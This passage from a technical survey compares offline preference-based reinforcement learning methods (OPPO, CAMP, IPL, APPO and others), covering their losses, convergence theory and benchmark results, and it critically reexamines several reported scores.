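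PreSa is the only one of the four methods that its developers tried with human labels. Gong and colleagues had people judge simulated cars at an intersection and in a U-turn. For comparison, they trained CPL on a single overall preference that reflected both progress and safety. Human evaluators, who did not know which method had produced each drive, rated 85 percent of PreSa's drives as safe, 77 percent of CPL's and 63 percent of the two-stage method's. They also judged PreSa slightly better at completing the task. If each of the three training runs contributed ten drives per task, PreSa's lead over CPL is about five safe drives out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

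## Information matching: OPPO

The contrastive methods use preferences to decide which recorded actions a policy should copy. OPPO (Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization) instead trains a policy to copy any recording from a summary of it, and uses the preferences to find the summary that produces the best behavior.

### Summarise a recording, then reproduce it

Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, gave this approach its name. Suppose someone wants a policy π(a|s, z) whose behaviour has some property z, such as ending at a particular place. If I(τ) measures that property in a trajectory τ, training should minimise

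$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\;\tau\sim\pi(\cdot|\cdot,z)}\big[D(I(\tau),z)\big],$$

where D measures the mismatch between what the policy did and what z asked for. Minimising this directly means running the policy many times. Hindsight offers a shortcut. A robot that set out for the door and ended up at the window has failed, but its recording is a perfect example of how to reach the window. For any recording, setting z = I(τ) makes the mismatch zero. So a program can label each recording with what it achieved and train the policy by imitation, with the label as an extra input.

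Many earlier algorithms fit this description and differ mainly in I, which can be the final state, the return or the whole trajectory. The best known, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), uses the return. It trains a transformer to predict each recorded action from the recent states and actions and the *return-to-go*, the undiscounted sum of rewards from that moment to the end of the recording. For the toy robot, the returns-to-go are 4 and then 2 in the recording with two steps, and 3 and then 0 in the recording with the lunge.

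To use the trained policy, a person enters a target return. If the target is 4, the robot steps and earns 2. The program subtracts this from the target, leaving 2, and the robot steps again. If the target is 3, the robot lunges. The method has no Q-function, so the robot doesn't choose actions by maximizing estimated value, which could lead it to choose a somersault whose value was overestimated.

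But someone has to choose the target. No toy recording has a return of 10, so the network's response to that target would be unreliable. When Chen and colleagues varied the target, the achieved returns followed it closely, and in one Atari game the policy could extrapolate beyond the highest recorded return. Their targets were on the scale of a known reward function, whereas a reward model trained on preferences has an arbitrary zero, so nobody knows which target to choose.

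It is also uncertain how much the conditioning helps. Across eight robot datasets, Decision Transformer averaged about 55 points, while plain imitation of the best 10 percent of recordings averaged about 57. Decision Transformer did much better than such imitation on Atari games, where data were scarce.

### How OPPO trains

Kang and colleagues replace the return with a learned summary of the trajectory, and the target return with a learned point in the same space. Their encoder I_θ is a transformer that maps a recorded trajectory to this summary, a context vector z of 16 numbers (8 for the half-cheetah). The policy is another transformer, which predicts the next action from z and the recent states and actions.

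This structure resembles the Bi-directional Decision Transformer of Furuta and colleagues, whose encoder reads future states in reverse order. They tested how well it imitated held-out recordings by measuring how far the robot's speeds differed from the recorded speeds. With 20 steps of context, the average mismatch was 0.63, compared with 0.84 for the best of their simpler learned summaries.

The reconstruction loss for OPPO is

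$$L_{\text{HIM}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(I_\theta(\tau),I_\theta(\tau_z))+\ell(\tau,\tau_z)\big],\qquad z=I_\theta(\tau),$$

where τ_z is the trajectory that the policy produces when it receives z, and ℓ is the squared error. Nobody can produce τ_z from fixed data, because that would mean running the policy. Kang and colleagues write that in practice the second term is enough, and their code builds on Decision Transformer. Training therefore comes down to predicting the recorded actions with z as an extra input.

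The preferences enter through the ideal point z*, a vector of the same length as z that training adjusts directly. Write z⁺ for the summary of the trajectory a person preferred and z⁻ for the summary of the rejected one. The triplet loss is

$$L_{\text{PM}}=\max\big(\lVert z^*-z^+\rVert-\lVert z^*-z^-\rVert+m,\;0\big),$$

with a margin m of 1. If z* is at a distance of 5 from the preferred trajectory and 4 from the rejected one, the loss is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. Gradient descent then pulls z* towards z⁺ and pushes it away from z⁻. Once the distances are 4 and 5, the loss is zero and the comparison has no further effect. A tie has no effect at all, because the printed formula then feeds the encoder the same half-and-half mixture of the two trajectories as both z⁺ and z⁻.

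Training alternates between two updates:

1. The program draws a batch of recordings, with or without labels, and updates the policy and the encoder. The loss is L_HIM plus smaller weights on the triplet loss and on a term that limits the length of the summaries.
2. It draws a batch of labelled pairs and uses the triplet loss to update the encoder and z*.

Both updates change the encoder because its summaries must hold enough detail to reproduce a recording and must also place preferred recordings near z*. The triplet loss does not change the policy's weights. The policy learns to imitate all the recordings, from worst to best, depending on the z it receives. At test time it always receives z*, so nobody has to choose a target return.

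### Preference as closeness to an ideal

Kang and colleagues base the triplet loss on the assumption that a labeller imagines an ideal trajectory, judges how similar two recordings are to it, and prefers the more similar one. They compare this with the regret model, but regret measures lost value, while OPPO measures distance in a space that the encoder can reshape.

That freedom makes the assumption weaker than it sounds. If people rank trajectories consistently, the encoder can put the best one at distance 1 from z*, the next at distance 2, and so on, so that the distances reproduce the ranking regardless of what people based it on.

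The triplet loss discards the strength of a preference. If 60 percent of labellers prefer one trajectory to another, the average loss is lowest when the preferred trajectory is closer to z* by exactly 1, and the same is true if 95 percent prefer it. The Bradley-Terry formula would instead fit a score difference of 0.41 in the first case and 2.94 in the second.

OPPO also learns a single ideal point, z*, for all labellers. Suppose half of them want a robot to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the encoder puts the two routes at −1 and +1 on a line. The average loss is lowest for any z* between −0.5 and 0.5. A policy given a point in this range may do something that no labeller wanted, such as driving into the obstacle. A reward model would give the two routes equal rewards, and the policy trained in the second stage could take either.

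### Results with scripted labels

The main experiment used the medium-replay, medium-expert and *medium* datasets from D4RL for each of the hopper, the walker and the half-cheetah. The medium dataset comes from a single policy that scores about a third as much as an expert. A scripted teacher supplied 50,000 labels per dataset, and Kang and colleagues averaged three training runs. The table also shows the results when they gave OPPO's policy the summary of the highest-return recording instead of z*.

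| Dataset | OPPO with z* | OPPO with best recording's z | Decision Transformer, learned reward | Decision Transformer, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 108.0 ± 5.1 | 94.2 ± 24.3 | 95.6 ± 27.3 | 111.0 ± 0.5 |
| Hopper medium | 86.3 ± 3.2 | 55.8 ± 7.9 | 73.3 ± 3.0 | 76.6 ± 3.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 78.6 ± 26.3 | 72.5 ± 22.2 | 87.8 ± 4.7 |
| Walker medium-expert | 105.0 ± 2.4 | 106.5 ± 9.1 | 109.7 ± 0.1 | 109.2 ± 0.3 |
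| Walker medium | 85.0 ± 2.9 | 64.9 ± 24.9 | 81.1 ± 2.1 | 80.9 ± 3.1 |
| Walker medium-replay | 71.7 ± 4.4 | 55.7 ± 24.8 | 80.4 ± 4.4 | 79.6 ± 3.1 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 89.6 ± 0.8 | 48.3 ± 14.4 | 88.4 ± 0.7 | 86.8 ± 1.3 |
| Half-cheetah medium | 43.4 ± 0.2 | 42.5 ± 3.9 | 43.2 ± 0.2 | 43.4 ± 0.1 |
| Half-cheetah medium-replay | 39.8 ± 0.2 | 35.6 ± 8.5 | 38.8 ± 0.3 | 39.2 ± 0.3 |
| Total | 717.7 | 581.9 | 683.0 | 714.5 |

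OPPO scores 35 points more in total than Decision Transformer with a learned reward. All of this lead comes from the three hopper datasets, and OPPO is 7 points behind on the other six combined. Two of the three hopper comparisons are very noisy, so OPPO clearly wins only on hopper-medium.

The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage, because at test time Kang and colleagues gave it the target returns from the original Decision Transformer paper. Those targets suit the true reward, but a learned reward can have a different scale.

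Even the runs with true rewards vary between papers. Chen and colleagues' published scores for Decision Transformer on these nine datasets total 672.6, about 42 points below the 714.5 in the table, and that gap is larger than OPPO's lead.

The comparison between z* and the best recording's z is more striking, with totals of 717.7 and 581.9. Kang and colleagues infer that OPPO behaves better than any trajectory in the data. But the 581.9 measures the policy's attempts to imitate the best recordings, and some of those attempts failed badly. Half of the half-cheetah medium-expert data is expert behaviour, which scores around 100, yet the policy reached only 48.3 with the best recording's z. On walker medium-expert, it scored 93.4 with the *worst* recording's z. So z controls the policy only loosely, and z* works better than the z of any single recording the team tried.

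### What the preferences contribute

Kang and colleagues tested whether the encoder needs to learn from the preferences by training a version in which the triplet loss updated only z*. The total score on the three medium-replay datasets fell from 200.4 to 184.2. For comparison, Chen and colleagues scored 181.8 on the same datasets by imitating the best 10 percent of recordings, chosen by true return.

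The total over all nine datasets fell from 717.7 to 679.8, and again most of the drop was on the hopper. When the researchers plotted the summaries in two dimensions, the clusters of good and bad recordings had disappeared on eight of the nine. They concede in an appendix that this did not hurt performance much. Searching for z* among summaries that ignore preferences still achieves most of the original score.

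The number of labels matters more on some data than on others. The table shows scores for the hopper.

| Hopper dataset | 50,000 labels | 1,000 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 108.0 ± 5.1 | 102.9 ± 3.2 | 104.9 ± 4.1 |
| Medium | 86.3 ± 3.2 | 90.8 ± 2.0 | 77.5 ± 12.8 |
| Medium-replay | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 60.4 ± 3.0 | 68.5 ± 22.8 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that OPPO is robust to the amount of feedback. That is fair for medium-expert, where half the recordings are good. On the more mixed medium-replay recordings, the score dropped by 28 points with 1,000 labels. That drop matters because few projects could collect 50,000 human labels. However, OPPO did much better on the same recordings with a few hundred human labels, which is hard to reconcile with this test.

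### Where the ideal point can end up

Kang and colleagues do not prove a counterpart to CPL's theorem, so nothing guarantees that z* produces good behaviour.

Suppose the summaries of three recordings lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and people always prefer the higher number. Placing z* at 3 satisfies every comparison. For the best two recordings, the loss is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. Placing z* at 100 also gives a loss of 97 − 98 + 1 = 0. But the policy has only received summaries between 1 and 3, so its response to 100 is unpredictable. DPPO has the same flaw without λ.

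OPPO limits the length of the recordings' summaries, but it constrains z* only through weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks trained numbers slightly at every step. At the values listed for most datasets, weight decay would shrink z* by about 1 percent over 100,000 steps.

The published distances suggest that z* does drift away from the data. On hopper medium-expert, every recording is between 12.4 and 16.4 units from z*, so none is close to it. Kang and colleagues also measured the distance from z* to the summary of an expert's trajectory. On half-cheetah medium, the expert was closer to z* than almost every recording. On walker medium-replay, 93 percent of the recordings were closer than the expert, and on hopper medium about 70 percent were. Yet OPPO has its clearest lead on hopper medium, so these distances are a poor guide to how well the policy performs.

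Other limits come from imitating outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls *stitching* the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Suppose one recording reaches a doorway quickly and then wanders off, while another reaches it slowly and then heads straight for the goal. A Q-function learns that the doorway is valuable and combines the fast start with the good finish. A policy that reproduces recordings has no example of the two together. OPPO's policy has the same design and probably shares the problem. However, its transformers use a context of only 20 steps, so z* may describe a good stretch of behaviour instead of a whole recording.

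Summaries of outcomes also don't separate skill from luck. If a recording contains a winning lottery ticket, a policy that tries to reproduce it can buy a ticket but can't make it win. The simulated robots' movements involve almost no chance, so these benchmarks would not expose the problem.

### CAMP: generating plans from a preferred summary

In *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024) keep OPPO's encoder and ideal point but replace the policy. In their method, CAMP, a diffusion model generates a plan of the next 20 states (100 for the hopper) from the current state and the ideal point. A smaller network then predicts the action that leads from each state to the next.

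Their encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each trajectory instead of a single point. To train it, they add a new loss to OPPO's triplet loss:

$$\text{KL}(p^+\,\|\,p^*)+\frac{1}{\text{KL}(p^-\,\|\,p^*)},$$

where p⁺, p⁻ and p* are the distributions for the preferred trajectory, the rejected one and the ideal. In one dimension and with a variance of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance. If the ideal is at a distance of 1 from the preferred trajectory and 2 from the rejected one, the new loss is 0.5 + 1/2 = 1. At distances of 4 and 5 it is 8 + 1/12.5 = 8.08, although the triplet loss is zero in both cases. The new term therefore keeps the ideal point near the recordings people liked. Yu and colleagues add it to separate good recordings from bad ones and do not mention this advantage, but it addresses OPPO's drift directly.

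They also found that a diffusion model can ignore the summary it receives. With Decision Diffuser, an earlier model that takes a target return, a higher target did not reliably produce a better plan on hopper medium-expert. CAMP therefore rewards *mutual information* between the summary and the plan, which is how much one reveals about the other. An extra network estimates the summary from the plan, and training favours plans that make this estimate more accurate.

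At one step, the printed derivation wrongly treats a trajectory and its summary as independent, and the resulting penalty is smallest when the extra network gives the same output for every trajectory. The code presumably does something more useful, because adding the penalty raised the score on walker medium-expert from 79.9 to 104.8 and on hopper medium-expert from 93.8 to 108.9. The gains on the three other locomotion datasets tested were 4 points or less.

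### A failed replication

Yu and colleagues also ran OPPO's official code with its default settings and five random seeds. The scores they obtained, all with scripted labels, were much lower than the published ones.

| Dataset | Plain imitation | OPPO, re-run | CAMP | PT + IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 52.3 | 99.5 ± 23.5 | 108.9 ± 1.0 | 44.0 ± 8.8 |
| Hopper medium | 53.5 | 48.7 ± 4.2 | 59.3 ± 0.8 | 25.7 ± 1.2 |
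| Hopper medium-replay | 29.8 | 29.7 ± 17.1 | 56.2 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 7.9 |
| Walker medium-expert | 99.0 | 97.8 ± 19.1 | 104.8 ± 3.0 | 110.4 ± 0.5 |
| Walker medium | 63.3 | 71.5 ± 5.8 | 73.9 ± 0.8 | 76.8 ± 6.5 |
| Walker medium-replay | 21.8 | 19.7 ± 10.3 | 60.5 ± 1.1 | 75.7 ± 3.9 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert | 56.0 | 89.6 ± 0.9 | 95.0 ± 2.1 | 86.8 ± 4.6 |
| Half-cheetah medium | 42.4 | 42.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.3 | 47.6 ± 0.1 |
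| Half-cheetah medium-replay | 35.7 | 33.6 ± 2.4 | 40.5 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 2.0 |
| Average | 50.4 | 59.2 | 71.6 | 65.7 |

In the re-run, OPPO averaged 59.2, compared with 79.7 as published. Yu and colleagues suspect that it is sensitive to random seeds. The spread on hopper medium-replay fits that explanation, but the results on hopper medium do not. The five runs there averaged 48.7 with a standard deviation of 4.2, which unlucky seeds could not plausibly produce if the method really scores 86.3. A difference in settings or data seems more likely. On all three medium-replay datasets, the re-run did about as well as plain imitation, as if z* carried no information about what people prefer.

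CAMP beat the re-run of OPPO on all nine datasets, but its average is 8 points below OPPO's published average, so whether it improves on OPPO depends on which OPPO scores one trusts. CAMP had a higher average than the two-stage baseline, PT with IQL, but scored lower on six of the nine datasets. Its higher average comes mostly from hopper medium and hopper medium-expert, where PT with IQL did worse than plain imitation.

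### One ideal point per task

CAMP can also learn several tasks at once, with a separate ideal point for each. Its labels rank any recording of the target task above any recording of another task. On ten MetaWorld tasks with near-optimal data, CAMP succeeded in 68.9 percent of attempts. Two adaptations of OPPO succeeded in about 15 percent and failed every attempt on most tasks. Plain imitation reached 62.2 percent on the same data, so the adaptations may have been poor.

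For five new tasks, Yu and colleagues froze the diffusion model and learned only a new ideal point from labelled recordings of each task. CAMP averaged 35.8 percent. The paper reports an average of 17.8 for MTDiff, a diffusion method that uses true rewards and demonstrations, but the individual scores in the table average 25.9, which reduces CAMP's lead from 18 points to about 10. The same approach could give each group of labellers its own ideal point, provided someone knows which group each label came from.

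The experiments also bear on the "information bottleneck", the objection to single-number rewards that motivated OPPO. When Yu and colleagues cut the summary to one number, performance on the ten tasks fell sharply. Performance was also worse with 64 numbers, and they settled on 16. But with ten tasks, the single number also has to identify the task, so the result doesn't show that one number is too little for a robot that only has to run.

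### Later work brings the reward back

Some related methods from 2025 use similar tools alongside a reward model. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model to score individual state-action pairs, then maximises the score with an ordinary offline algorithm. It reports better results with this score than with earlier reward networks, including transformers.

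*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes two more methods. CLARIFY, like OPPO, builds preference information into its summaries of trajectories, but it uses those summaries to choose which pairs to show people. DTR adds a return-conditioned sequence model, in the style of Decision Transformer, to learning with a reward model. This restrains stitching, because a Q-function trained on inaccurate rewards can join pieces of recordings into a plan that only looks good. The sequence model's inability to stitch helps prevent this, though it is a weakness when the rewards are accurate.

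## Fitting a Q-function to preferences: IPL

IPL (Inverse Preference Learning) removes only the reward network and, unlike OPPO, still learns a Q-function. Hejna and Sadigh base the method on the observation that, for a fixed policy, the Q-function and the reward function contain the same information, so there is no need to learn both.

### Running the Bellman equation backwards

The Bellman equation splits the value of an action into the reward it earns now and the discounted value of the state it leads to:

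$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Reinforcement learning normally starts from the rewards and solves for Q. IPL starts from Q and solves for the reward:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

If an action has a Q of 5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the next state is worth 4, the implicit reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4.

With finitely many states and actions, this is a system of linear equations, r = (I − γP)Q, where the matrix P holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy. When γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution for Q, so each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function and vice versa.

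The match holds only for a fixed policy. If Q is 5, the implied reward is 1.4 when the robot continues well and the next state is worth 4, but 3.2 when it continues badly and the next state is worth 2. A Q-function could therefore fit every label and still be the Q-function of a terrible policy. To avoid this, IPL takes V from an offline algorithm that estimates the value of the best policy.

Recordings contain only one next state per step, so in practice the program uses that state in place of the expectation. This is harmless for simulated robots, whose movements involve little chance, but it gives wrong rewards when outcomes are random. For example, a free lottery ticket that wins 10 half the time leads to a next state worth 5 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q is 4.5 and the true reward for taking the ticket is 0. But the implicit reward comes out as 4.5 − 9 = −4.5 after a win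 and 4.5 − 0 = +4.5 after a loss.

### Training Q on comparisons

IPL uses the implicit reward in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a learned reward. Suppose the preferred segment has implicit rewards of 1.4 and 1.3, and the rejected one has 0.5 and 1.4. The sums are 2.7 and 1.9, so the predicted probability of the observed preference is 0.69 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.37. Gradient descent then raises Q for both actions in the preferred segment and lowers it for both in the rejected one.

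In the main version of IPL, which builds on IQL, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a few labelled pairs and a batch of unlabelled steps. From each pair it cuts a random shorter stretch, such as 64 of the 100 steps, at the same place in both segments.
2. It updates Q to reduce the preference loss plus a penalty on large implicit rewards. The penalty covers the labelled and the unlabelled steps.
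3. It updates V with IQL's lopsided squared error, again on both kinds of data.
4. It updates the policy by imitating the recorded actions, each with a weight of exp(β(Q − V)).

IPL differs from IQL only in the second step, where IQL would move Q towards r + γV(s′). IPL removes the reward network but keeps dynamic programming (computing a state's value from the values of later states), and it still trains a Q-function, a value function and a policy.

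In a two-stage method, the reward model gives each unlabelled step a reward. In IPL, these steps affect Q only through the penalty, the square of Q(s, a) − γV(s′), which is the same as IQL's error for a step with a reward of zero. The penalty therefore spreads value backwards through the unlabelled recordings, but it also works against what Q has learned from the labelled pairs about similar steps.

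### Why the implicit rewards need a penalty

Adding 10 to every reward raises Q by 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100 when the discount factor is 0.9, and by 1,000 when it is 0.99. Comparisons don't fix the zero of the reward scale, so the labels don't prevent such a drift. Hejna and Sadigh explain that an algorithm that keeps improving its policy may then optimize toward a maximum that keeps rising. Consistent labels make this worse, because the preference loss keeps falling as the gap between winners and losers grows.

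The full loss is therefore

$$L_{\text{IPL}}=L_{\text{pref}}(Q)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big],$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to the λ in DPPO and CPL). An implicit reward of 1.4 costs 1.96, and the same reward shifted up by 10 costs 130, so training settles on rewards centred near zero.

The penalty also affects how IPL divides credit within a segment. Two steps with rewards of 1 and 1 have the same sum as two steps with rewards of 3 and −1, but the squared rewards add up to 2 rather than 10. IPL therefore spreads credit evenly across the steps, including any bad steps in a preferred segment, unless other comparisons support a different split.

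None of this recovers the labeller's zero point. IQ-Learn, a 2021 method that fits a Q-function to expert demonstrations, uses the same inversion and also needs a penalty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the penalty in IQ-Learn picks one reward function from a set of equivalent ones without identifying the true one. In IPL, the choice of reward function matters for tasks that can end early.

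Hejna and Sadigh removed parts of IPL in turn and measured the effect on datasets with human labels. The table gives returns on the usual scale for the hopper and walker, and success rates in percent for the robot arm, which lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. XQL is another offline algorithm that can replace IQL.

| Dataset | IPL | No penalty | No shortened segments | IPL with XQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
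| Hopper medium-replay | 73.6 | 10.4 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 74.5 | 52.8 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| Walker medium-replay | 59.9 | 4.9 | 58.5 | 57.8 |
| Walker medium-expert | 108.5 | 58.8 | 108.9 | 75.2 |
| Lift, one skilled operator | 97.6 | 85.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Lift, mixed operators | 87.2 | 52.6 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 74.8 | 25.4 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Can, mixed operators | 57.6 | 13.8 | 53.2 | 59.0 |
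| Average | 79.2 | 38.0 | 74.2 | 72.8 |

Without the penalty, the average fell by half. In Yu and colleagues' runs, the policy did worse on the two medium-replay datasets than plain imitation, which ignores the preference labels. Hejna and Sadigh suspect that the Q-values exploded. The drop was smaller on some of the recordings of more skilled behavior, probably because a policy that imitates a badly chosen part of good data still behaves fairly well.

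The penalty's exact strength seems to matter less than its presence. Performance changed little in many of the IPL experiments unless λ changed a lot, although the experiments used 0.5 for locomotion and 4 for the robot arm.

Shortening the segments helped mainly on hopper medium-expert. It is slightly risky because the shorter segment keeps the label of the full one. If a hopper lost a comparison because it fell in the last second, a shorter segment that ends before the fall is still labeled the loser.

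### What the convergence theorem covers

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the best policy for the reward function

$$r^\star=\arg\min_r\big[L_{\text{pref}}(r)+\lambda\,\psi(r)\big],$$

where ψ is the penalty. They assume that the underlying algorithm finds the optimal policy when it knows the reward, and that the penalised loss is strictly convex, which gives it a single minimum. The squared penalty meets the second condition, because the problem is then a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients.

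The proof alternates between fitting Q and improving the policy. With the policy held fixed, Q is fitted until the loss reaches its minimum, at which point the implicit reward must be r*, whatever the policy. The policy is then improved and Q is fitted again. The implicit reward is still r*, but Q is now the Q-function of a better policy. Repeating these steps leads to the best policy for r*.

In theory, a two-stage method with the same penalty on its reward model would learn the same r* and the same policy as IPL. Any difference in the quality of the final behaviour must come from training neural networks with limited data and time.

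The theorem also describes a much simpler setting than the experiments. The proof assumes a finite table of states and actions, a penalty on every entry (including unrecorded ones), and fits that each run to completion. In the experiments, a network replaces the table, the penalty covers only recorded steps, and Q gets a single update before V and the policy change again.

### A reward that moves during training

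Those single updates cause IPL's main weakness. For the action with a Q of 5 whose next state is worth 4, if the next update raises that state's value to 5, the implicit reward drops from 1.4 to 0.5, even though the labels and Q have not changed. The preference loss then has to correct Q, which changes V again. A reward model, by contrast, stays fixed throughout the second stage.

Hejna and Sadigh describe it as a core limitation of IPL that the implicit reward and the policy both change during training, which sometimes makes learning less stable than with a fixed reward. They saw scores on the human-labelled datasets peak early and then decline. On hopper medium-replay, stopping at the peak would have raised IPL's score from 73.6 to above Preference Transformer's 84.5. The table above gives the scores after a million training steps. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that a better way of alternating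 between improving the policy and matching the preferences might help.

### From 500 to 4,000 comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL with few labels on datasets they built for five MetaWorld tasks. Each dataset contains 400 recordings: 100 from a noisy expert, 100 from the expert policy for a different arrangement of the same task, 100 from an expert at another task, and 100 of random movement. A program compared random 25-step segments by their summed true reward. The baseline was a plain reward network followed by IQL. The table shows success rates in percent, with the baseline first and IPL second.

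| Task | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 2,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 66.0 / 53.3 | 49.3 / 60.1 | 54.7 / 70.2 | 78.3 / 90.2 |
| Drawer open | 65.9 / 62.1 | 87.2 / 78.7 | 89.7 / 89.5 | 94.6 / 96.6 |
| Sweep into hole | 33.0 / 34.5 | 46.2 / 48.2 | 63.2 / 58.8 | 70.8 / 65.9 |
| Plate slide | 54.6 / 52.9 | 57.2 / 55.8 | 23.9 / 55.4 | 55.2 / 54.9 |
| Assembly | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 5.5 |
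| Average | 44.0 / 40.7 | 48.1 / 48.9 | 46.3 / 55.1 | 60.3 / 62.6 |

IPL and the baseline perform similarly. IPL's largest average lead, at 2,000 labels, comes mostly from the baseline's collapse on plate sliding, where its runs varied widely. With 500 labels, the baseline was 13 points ahead on button pressing, and neither method could do the assembly task, although Hejna and Sadigh write that IPL consistently outperforms the baseline on both.

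Both methods trained only on the steps inside the labelled segments, so a run with 500 labels used at most 25,000 steps, while one with 4,000 labels could use up to 200,000. The table therefore does not separate the effect of more labels from that of more recorded behaviour. The scores are also the highest points of the learning curves, averaged over five runs, so they don't show any decline after the peak.

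### Small networks

IPL might have a clearer advantage when the networks are small, because a two-stage method has to use some of its parameters for a reward model. Hejna and Sadigh tested this with a simplified IPL with 64 units per layer. The baseline had either 64 units per layer or 35, which gives it almost the same total number of parameters as IPL. The table shows success rates averaged over the four label counts.

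| Task | Baseline, 35 units | Baseline, 64 units | IPL, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 87.4 | 51.8 | 80.4 |
| Drawer open | 15.0 | 51.0 | 94.5 |
| Sweep into hole | 39.8 | 48.2 | 58.5 |
| Plate slide | 52.1 | 48.2 | 49.6 |

IPL won easily on the drawer task and clearly on the sweeping task. On the button task, the smallest baseline beat IPL at every label count. Hejna and Sadigh think the larger baseline overfitted there.

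However, the comparison overstates IPL's advantage. The small version of IPL builds on AWAC, which needs neither a separate value network nor a second Q-network. The published parameter totals fit a baseline with five networks and an IPL with two, so only one of the three networks IPL omits is the reward model. Nobody reported results for a two-stage method built on AWAC, which would have needed three networks and could have used about 49 units per layer instead of 35 within the same parameter budget.

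More surprisingly, small IPL did better than the full-size version, averaging 70.7 percent against 64.2 over the same four tasks. Either the larger networks overfitted or AWAC suits these tasks better than IQL.

### Swapping the offline algorithm

IPL can use any algorithm that estimates the value of the best policy. With XQL, it replaces IQL's value update with one that fits a soft maximum over the recorded actions:

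$$V(s)=\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\big],$$

where μ is the behaviour policy. If the recordings of the toy robot contain steps (Q = 3.8) and lunges (Q = 3) in equal numbers, V is 3.48 for α = 1 and 3.73 for α = 0.1.

In the main text, Hejna and Sadigh report results for XQL on four datasets, and it beats IQL on three of them. The appendix adds the other four, including hopper medium-expert, where XQL scores 20 points below IQL, and walker medium-expert, where it scores 33 points below. IPL works with another algorithm, but its results depend heavily on which algorithm is used.

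### A harder test by another group

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested IPL on new MetaWorld data collected from robots that were still learning. Offline algorithms can score well on D4RL even when the rewards are random or constant, whereas wrong rewards lead to failure on the new data. A good D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what people prefer.

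Kang and Oh (2025) later tested their method, APPO, on the same recordings in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows success rates in percent with 500 scripted labels. The first three columns come from the 2024 test and the last two from Kang and Oh, who reran the two-stage baseline.

| Task | IQL, true rewards | Two-stage | IPL | Two-stage, re-run | APPO |
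|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press from above | 88.3 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 10.1 | 53.5 |
| Same, behind a wall | 56.3 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 64.3 |
| Box close | 93.4 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 29.1 | 18.2 |
| Dial turn | 75.4 | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.4 | 81.0 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 79.8 | 27.2 | 87.0 | 26.8 |
| Sweep into hole | 78.8 | 24.8 | 32.2 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| Drawer open | 100.0 | 98.1 | 19.0 | 98.0 | 87.7 |
| Lever pull | 98.5 | 50.5 | 31.2 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
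| Average | 86.1 | 40.4 | 23.8 | 49.2 | 53.9 |

IPL beat the plain two-stage baseline on three tasks and fell far behind on most of the others. With 1,000 labels, IPL averaged 29.9 and the baseline 43.8, and the ranking on each task did not change.

Results on drawer opening depend heavily on the test. With 500 labels, IPL reached 62 percent in Hejna and Sadigh's experiment but 19 percent in the newer test, while the baseline rose from 66 to 98 percent. The two tests use different recordings and score the policies differently. The newer one averages the last five policies of each run instead of taking the best point on the curve, so a method that peaks early would score lower. No one has tested the two differences separately, so it is unknown how much of IPL's deficit comes from the scoring.

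### APPO: caution about unrecorded actions

APPO uses IPL's inversion but trains a reward model first, so it is not a direct method. It then looks for a Q-function whose implicit rewards agree with the reward model r̂ about the difference between any two segments:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big|\big[r_Q(\sigma^1)-r_Q(\sigma^0)\big]-\big[\hat r(\sigma^1)-\hat r(\sigma^0)\big]\Big|+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,a)\big].$$

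The second term lowers Q for the actions the policy would choose and raises it for the recorded ones. An unrecorded action can then get a high Q-value only if the preferences strongly support it. Kang and Oh describe training as a game in which the policy is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, while the Q-function is trained to rate the policy as low as it can while still fitting the preferences.

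This more cautious method has a guarantee for finite data, which IPL lacks. To bring the policy within ε of the best one, the number of labels has to grow with C²/ε², where C is the largest ratio, over all whole trajectories, of a trajectory's probability under the best policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy picks the right action half the time, C doubles with every step and passes a million after 20 steps. Kang and Oh cite an earlier proof that no algorithm for offline learning from preferences can avoid a dependence on whole trajectories.

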